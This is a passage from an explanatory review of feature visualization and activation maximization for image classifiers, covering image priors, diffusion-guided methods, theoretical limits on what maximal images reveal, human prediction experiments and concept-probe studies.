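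More natural pictures also had lower class scores. Removing the transparency map, the random crops and the added noise raised the average score from 5.1 to 11.7 but made the pictures less natural on both measures. Fel and colleagues concede that showing a spurious feature may require a picture that departs from the natural strengths. A constraint that makes the pictures more natural could therefore hide a feature the classifier uses.

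### Matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün and colleagues match a synthesized image to its reference photographs one channel (the grid of activations from one filter) at a time. Their method sorts the channel's activations by size, both for the image and for each photograph, and averages the photographs' sorted lists. The largest activation in the synthesized image gets the largest averaged value as its target, the second largest gets the second, and so on. If a channel has the activations (5, 1, 3) and the averaged list is (4, 2, 0), the targets are (4, 0, 2). The search reduces the squared differences between the activations and their targets, along with penalties on total variation and the norm.

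Matching the reference activations discourages repetition, since ten wheels would produce too many high activations if the references show only two. But the loss for a class visualization doesn't include the class score. Suppose half the reference photographs of phones show a hand, which produces an activation of 4 at one position of a "hand" channel and zero elsewhere. The averaged list then starts with 2, so the search favors images with about half as much hand, even if the classifier gives that channel no weight. The picture therefore shows what the photographs of the class contain, as far as the network's hidden layers represent it. The researchers also tried relevance weights for class outputs, which could reduce this problem.

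The table gives part of their evaluation. It shows how often the network under study and CLIP each recognized the class in the network's own pictures.

| Network and method | Recognized by the network itself (%) | Recognized by CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older Fourier method | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| ResNet50, MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 |
| ResNet50, DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 |
| ResNet50, matched activations | 99.9 | 66.6 |
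| ViT-L-16, older Fourier method | 25.3 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L-16, MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 |
| ViT-L-16, matched activations | 99.8 | 68.2 |

DeepInversion is an earlier method that uses both the class score and activation statistics. CLIP recognized slightly more of the synthesized images from the transformer, ViT-L-16, than of the real photographs, of which it recognized 64.8 per cent. In the ResNet50 comparison, it recognized 69.1 per cent of the photographs. The transformer's result is good for recognizability, but an image of a phone in a hand counts as correct whether the hand came from the classifier or from the references.

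The MACO results are hard to reconcile with those of Fel and colleagues. In their study, other classifiers recognized most of the MACO pictures made with a ResNet, while here the ResNet recognized fewer than a third of the pictures made with it. The two groups used different versions of ResNet and different settings, which may explain some of the difference.

In one study, 58 people described pictures in their own words without knowing the class, and the researchers measured how close each description was to the class name. Even the weakest 5 per cent of the matched pictures reached a similarity of nearly 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods. This too measures whether people recognize the class, so it doesn't show whether the classifier uses everything in the picture.

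### Diffusion models, with and without text prompts

To reveal spurious features, *Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model produce pictures with a high activation. *Diffexplainer* adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt, which needn't correspond to actual words, while *DEXTER* looks for words. *DEXTER* also compares its results with human judgements on 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, using a robust ResNet50. People had marked all five main features as spurious in 15 of the classes and none in the other 15.

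A text prompt brings in associations from the diffusion model's own training. A prompt close to "dumbbell" may produce a gym and a weightlifter whether or not they raise the classifier's dumbbell score.

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticized both text prompts and hand-made constraints. They start from the set of all image distributions with at least a given average activation, and choose the one closest to natural images. As a measure of distance they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q(x)/p(x) over pictures from q. The solution is

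q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x)),

where s(x) is the activation and β sets how strongly it counts. If s(x) is log p(c | x) and β is 1, this is the same distribution as in the 2019 survey, for a fixed class.

Zhou and colleagues object that a hand-made penalty adds its own bias, as total variation does by favoring smooth pictures. The search also finds only the most probable picture, which may look nothing like a typical one from the same distribution. If AlexNet's 154,587 input values were independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance one, the most probable image would be uniformly blank, but a typical image would be static with a norm of about 393.

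They object to text prompts because the search can reach only pictures that some prompt would produce, and many internal features are hard to put into words. For one feature of DINOv3, *DEXTER* reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used two scores at once, the activation of a feature and the match with a description of a great white shark. The four pictures they compared all had activations between 16.1 and 17.7, but their match with the description ranged from 4.2 to 40.8 and their content differed greatly. A high activation therefore doesn't show that the feature accounts for everything in the picture. Zhou and colleagues accept methods guided by a class label for finding that class's spurious features, but not for describing an internal feature.

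Their own method, EnergyDPS, uses a diffusion model without text input. At each step, the model estimates the finished picture from the current noisy one. The method then computes how the activation on that estimate changes with the noisy picture, and adds a multiple of this gradient to the usual denoising step. The resulting images follow the distribution above only approximately, because the exact correction depends on an unknown quantity.

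Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on 100 random features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, with activations at similar levels for all methods. On QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored 0.58, MACO 0.42 and Diffexplainer 0.33. Four people who didn't know which method had made the pictures rated how clearly each set of four showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. Each rater gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.13 to 1.33 points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

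### Crossing priors with classifiers

Comparing several priors on one classifier, and several classifiers with one prior, would help separate the two sources. In the table of hands and phones, changing the classifier multiplies the odds of a hand by 9 under either prior, and changing the prior multiplies them by 9 for either classifier. Such a comparison measures only differences between classifiers or between priors, so it also needs a baseline, such as a classifier known to ignore hands or pictures of phones from the prior alone.

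Researchers have already varied the prior for a fixed classifier. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows pictures from seven methods for the same CaffeNet classes, but compares only their colours and structure. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They concluded that a narrow prior can distort the results. They don't report how many of the new pictures contained faces, which would have directly measured what the prior adds.

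Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, varied the classifier instead. They used Stable Diffusion to find pictures that maximize

p_f(c | x) − p_g(c | x),

the difference between two classifiers' probabilities for the same class. They compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. CLIP labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon", and stone bridges "steel arch bridge". Real photographs from a large collection led to the same mistakes, so these weren't peculiar to the diffusion model.

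A shared prior can't by itself explain why two classifiers disagree about the same picture. But this objective favours features that only one classifier uses. If both rely equally on hands, adding a hand may change neither the difference between their outputs nor the conclusion drawn from it. Augustin and colleagues also used the same diffusion model to maximize and minimize a single hidden unit. This linked a unit that people had marked as spurious for "fiddler crab" to sand.

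Some studies have varied both the network and the method. Görgün and colleagues tested 17 combinations, and Fel and colleagues tested nine. They measured realism and recognizability, but no study seems to have counted contextual objects across these kinds of combinations. Running two or more object detectors on the images would be a start, since a single detector may share the classifier's biases.

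In this comparison, a difference in the number of hands could still reflect how well the generator suits each network. The 2016 generator worked best with CaffeNet, whose codes it had learned to invert, and produced worse pictures with GoogLeNet and the worst with ResNet. Networks may also need different search settings.

Varying β avoids this problem, because the prior and the network both stay the same. If a hand raises the activation by Δs, then

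log odds of a hand = log prior odds + βΔs.

The prior sets the value at β = 0, and the network sets the slope. The line is straight only if the hand has the same effect in every picture, which may not be true. For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues found that pictures with low activations showed parts of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At higher activations, the ball appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. This is one illustrated case without counts, but it suggests that the amount of context can depend on how far the search pushes the activation, even when the prior and network are fixed.

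## What an image at the maximum can tell about the classifier

Even if we know that the arm in a dumbbell picture comes from the classifier and not from the image prior, the picture shows the class score for only one, extreme image. People usually want to know what the classifier does with ordinary photographs, and two classifiers can give the same image their highest score while disagreeing about almost every other image.

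### Two scores with the same maximum

Let d be 1 if an image shows a dumbbell and 0 if it doesn't, and let a be defined the same way for an arm. One classifier computes its "dumbbell" score as 3d + a, and another computes it as 4da.

| Image | 3d + a | 4da |
|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell with arm | 4 | 4 |
| Dumbbell alone | 3 | 0 |
| Arm alone | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Both classifiers' scores peak at 4 for a dumbbell with an arm, so a search that finds the maximum produces the same picture for both. But for a dumbbell on a shop shelf, the classifier that adds the features gives a score of 3, while the one that multiplies them gives a score no higher than it gives an empty room.

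This example has no image prior, and the arm raises the picture's score for both classifiers, but we can't see by how much. We could find out by removing the arm, because the score would drop to 3 for one classifier and to 0 for the other. Tests on photographs supply this kind of information.

An ordinary network could compute 4da with a single hidden unit, because 4da equals 4 max(0, d + a − 1) when d and a are 0 or 1. In this form, both scores are piecewise linear and convex (they never curve downward), and adding a feature never lowers either score. Even someone who knew all of this in advance couldn't tell from the picture which score the classifier computes.

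### What the extremes can't guarantee

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, turned this objection into a theorem. They consider a unit whose activation f(x) lies between 0 and 1, on images x whose pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. They generously assume that the search works perfectly and finds both the image with the highest activation and the image with the lowest. The user then knows four things:

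x_max, x_min, f(x_max) and f(x_min).

From these four values, the user predicts the activation for every other image, using any rule. Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit and every rule, there is another unit with the same four values for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. In the dumbbell example, the correct scores for a dumbbell alone are 3 and 0, so any single guess is wrong by at least 1.5 for one of the two classifiers.

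Another theorem shows that no rule is guaranteed to succeed even at the easier task of telling whether an image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value. For example, the activation for an image of a dumbbell alone is closer to the maximum in one classifier and at the minimum in the other.

Geirhos and colleagues prove both results for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimize their average error on a dataset, for piecewise linear functions, and for functions that never decrease when an input rises. Even knowing that the function is linear doesn't help unless it has only one input. Suppose the activation is w_d d + w_a a, where d and a can now take any value from 0 to 1. Weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give a minimum of 0 when the two features are absent and a maximum of 1 when both are fully present. But a dumbbell alone gives an activation of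 0.9 with the first weights and 0.1 with the second.

It would help somewhat to know that the activation changes by at most L per unit of distance between images. Every image within a distance r of x_max would then have an activation of at least f(x_max) − Lr. Geirhos and colleagues find that this bound is enough to tell whether an image's activation is closer to its maximum or minimum value only if L is small.

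*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested 12 class outputs of a robust ResNet50, using ten reference photographs for each. Some images silenced the output while staying fairly close to the reference photograph, and others kept the activation at the same level despite being far from it. The results were similar when the reference was a synthesized image with a very high activation.

The theorem proves that some network would mislead the user, but not how often the networks people actually train do so. It also measures the largest error over all possible images, including static, so a rule could fail badly on static and still work well on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar results hold for other measures of error, but with constants that depend on the number of pixels. The guaranteed average error could therefore be very small for a large image.

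### Whether the network processes the picture like a photograph

Geirhos and colleagues also ran an experiment on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. They reasoned that if a "cat" picture explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do on the way to the class score. They synthesized pictures for the class outputs with the method from *Feature Visualization* and compared activations layer by layer. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation r, which is high when two images put the units in a similar order from weakest to strongest. They then rescaled it, which amounts to computing

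(r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different),

where r_picture compares a class's picture with its photographs, r_same compares photographs of the same class, and r_different compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means that the picture is as similar to the photographs of its class as they are to each other. A value of 0 means that it is no more similar than a photograph of something else.

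The value was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where the activations for cat photographs were about as dissimilar to those for the "cat" picture as to those for pizza photographs. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a good picture could differ from photographs in its fine texture, but the mismatch extended to layers whose units respond to parts of objects. But the comparison includes every unit in a layer, even units that hardly affect the class. A picture of ten overlapping cat faces in odd colours might activate the right face detectors and still have a low correlation. The experiment gives a good reason to doubt that the picture reaches its score in the usual way, but an arm in the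 picture might still affect the score in a photograph.

The paper also shows that someone with access to a network can deliberately change its visualizations while hardly affecting how it handles photographs. Visualizations are therefore not a reliable way to audit a network that someone else trained.

Current networks, like the 2014 Inception-V1, can give high scores to images without the usual visual content. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested white images with a few coloured dots, which changed less than 1 per cent of the values. OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, gave these images an average similarity of 0.331 to the description of the intended ImageNet class, compared with 0.267 for photographs of the class and 0.176 for a plain white image. It ranked the intended class first among 1,000 for 94.1 per cent of the images. The paper also used DINOv3 to measure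 how well an image matches the average of a class's photographs. On this measure the intended class ranked first for 85.8 per cent of the images, although their average similarity was slightly lower than that of photographs.

Gupta and colleagues also blended the dotted images with photographs of the same class. The similarity often dropped sharply partway through, below that of either image, and recovered as the blend approached the photograph. They take this as a sign that the dots and the photographs reach a high similarity in different ways. Part of the drop may occur simply because blending a photograph with a nearly white image washes it out. But the dotted images alone show that a high similarity doesn't require a recognizable object.

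### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If a picture explains a unit, people who have seen it should be better at predicting how the unit responds to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this for hidden channels of Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images for a channel, which were either synthesized pictures or ImageNet photographs with extreme activations. They then saw two new photographs, one with a very high activation and one with a very low activation, and had to pick the one with the high activation. Guessing would be right half the time.

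Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthesized pictures, 92 per cent of the time with photographs, and close to chance with no reference images. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. An experiment with 23 more people confirmed the advantage of photographs and found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65 per cent for synthesized pictures and 73 per cent for photographs. Photographs were better even for channels chosen because their synthesized pictures were easy to interpret.

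Synthesized pictures clearly helped, but the task gave the photographs an advantage. The reference photographs and the correct answer both came from the photographs with the highest activations, so people could succeed by matching their general appearance. For example, if a channel responds to wheels and its top photographs all show cars on roads, someone who thinks it responds to roads will usually still pick the right photograph.

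Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues set a harder task in their 2021 study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked which copy activated the channel more. The researchers placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. They recruited 323 people online, and the two lead researchers also did the task as experts.

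| Reference images | Online participants correct (%) | Experts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized pictures | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
| Both | 67 | 68 |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

Among the online participants, only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Always picking the copy that hides less of the main object, without using the reference images, gave the right answer about 63 per cent of the time. People who had seen synthesized pictures also agreed with each other less than people who had seen photographs, scoring 0.14 compared with 0.33 on the same scale as the pathologists' kappa.

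These results count against the claim that synthesized pictures are better than photographs at isolating what causes a response. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a square of 90 by 90 pixels can cover several features, which limits how much any reference image could help. Both studies also used only one network and one way of synthesizing pictures. When Fel and colleagues ran a similar task, their MACO pictures helped people significantly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that accuracy depended on the network as well as the kind of picture.

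### Probes for objects and probes for surroundings

The human studies measured how well people predict activations, but didn't test whether people can tell from a picture that a unit relies on an object's surroundings. A study of concept probes comes closer to addressing that question. A concept probe is a small linear classifier that uses the activations in one layer of a trained network to decide whether a photograph shows, for example, a car.

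Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 concepts on the activations of a ResNet50. For each concept, they used 50 photographs that showed it and 50 that didn't. What they call classifier probes learned only from these labels. Their segmentation probes learned from masks that marked the object's position, which favours features located on the object itself. For each probe, they then synthesized an image that maximized

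v·f(x) / ‖f(x)‖,

where v is the list of the probe's weights and f(x) the layer's activations.

In a comparison of pictures for six concepts, those for the classifier probes showed more of the surroundings than those for the other kind of probe, with more water around the boat, more road with the car, and more grass or hay with the horse. The network and the search method were the same for both kinds of probe, so the difference probably came from the probes.

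A test on photographs supported this reading. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with random ones that didn't contain the concept, then measured accuracy again on the task, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Probe | Accuracy, original backgrounds (%) | Accuracy, random backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| Classifier, same weights at every position | 84.8 | 57.1 |
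| Segmentation, same weights at every position | 72.8 | 60.7 |

The classifier probes lost about 28 points and the segmentation probes lost 4 or 12, so the synthesized pictures had correctly indicated which probes depended more on the surroundings. Still, the segmentation probes did not reliably track the object. With new backgrounds they were right only about 60 per cent of the time. In the version with separate weights for each position, only 23 per cent of their positive evidence came from inside the object, compared with 16 per cent for the classifier probes.

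A more direct comparison involved a probe that had never seen its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected photographs without a car that the "car" probe had mistaken for photographs of cars, and trained another probe to detect these. Across all the concepts, probes of this kind were still right 74 per cent of the time on average, compared with 81 per cent for the normal ones. The researchers then removed from the normal car probe whatever it shared with the one that had never seen a car. If u and v are the weights of the two probes, both scaled to length 1, the corrected weights are

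v − (u·v)u.

Plants and road were much less prominent in the picture synthesized for the corrected probe. Only the weights had changed, so this is good evidence that the scenery in the original picture came from the probe and not from the constraints on the image.

The pictures didn't show every cue the probes used. Using heat maps, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps because those corners show whether there is sky. They report that other kinds of visualization don't easily reveal this. The reason may be that the search randomly rotates, rescales and crops the image, which makes it hard to preserve a cue that works only in one position.

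They also found the top-scoring photographs less useful than the synthesized pictures for identifying spurious correlations. Borowski and colleagues found photographs more useful for predicting how a unit responds to other ordinary photographs. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the unit detects cars or roads, as long as the two appear together. The difference matters when identifying spurious correlations, and a search may have the advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for it in that task.

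### Forming hypotheses and adding assumptions

Researchers who use activation maximization can accept most of these objections. Olah and colleagues had written that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding of a network. On this view, the arm in the dumbbell picture is a reason to test, with other methods, whether arms affect the classification. Similarly, a synthesized picture of a bird feeder for the hummingbird class led researchers to collect photographs of feeders without birds.

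Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the pictures to explore and to generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They also advise combining the pictures with photographs and other methods, and applying their layer-by-layer comparison to any new way of making the pictures.

People can form hypotheses without synthesizing images, so the images are worth the effort only if they suggest something people would otherwise miss. There is some evidence that they do, since Augustin and colleagues found more errors using synthesized images than using a language model's guesses.

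The other part of the defence is that we can conclude more from a picture if we know more about the network. Suppose a picture shows ten objects and we want to know the score for every combination of them. There are 1,024 combinations, and without further assumptions we would have to measure each one. But if the score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each object, 11 measurements are enough, one for the complete picture and one with each object removed.

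If an image scores 4 with both the dumbbell and the arm, 3 without the arm and 1 without the dumbbell, then the dumbbell contributes 3 and the arm 1, assuming their contributions add. An image with neither should then score 0, and measuring that fourth score tests the assumption. For a classifier that computes 4da, where d and a are 1 when the dumbbell and arm are present and 0 when they are absent, the first three scores are 4, 0 and 0. Adding separate contributions would predict a score of −4 for an image with neither, but the actual score is 0.

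If a classifier is linear and the norm penalty is known, you can recover its weights from the image alone, as in the earlier linear example. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the pixel values but has no norm penalty, so a search pushes every helpful feature to its limit, whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.1. Deep networks aren't linear, but Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with more linear structure so that their images would support stronger conclusions.

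An alternative to maximization is to match the activations of real photographs, as Görgün and colleagues do. They compared the results for five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map of the layer just below the class scores. The photographs formed five separate clusters. Images made with the older Fourier method all landed on a single point away from the photographs, while the matched images landed in the middle of the correct clusters. This is a real improvement, but it is unsurprising because the method adjusts images to have such activations.

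Pathologists also agreed more about pictures that reproduce average activations than about pictures that maximize a class score. Gustav and colleagues report an agreement of 0.58 for the first kind and 0.31 for the second, across nine tissue types. They still warn against treating either kind as a faithful reconstruction of how the network makes its decisions.
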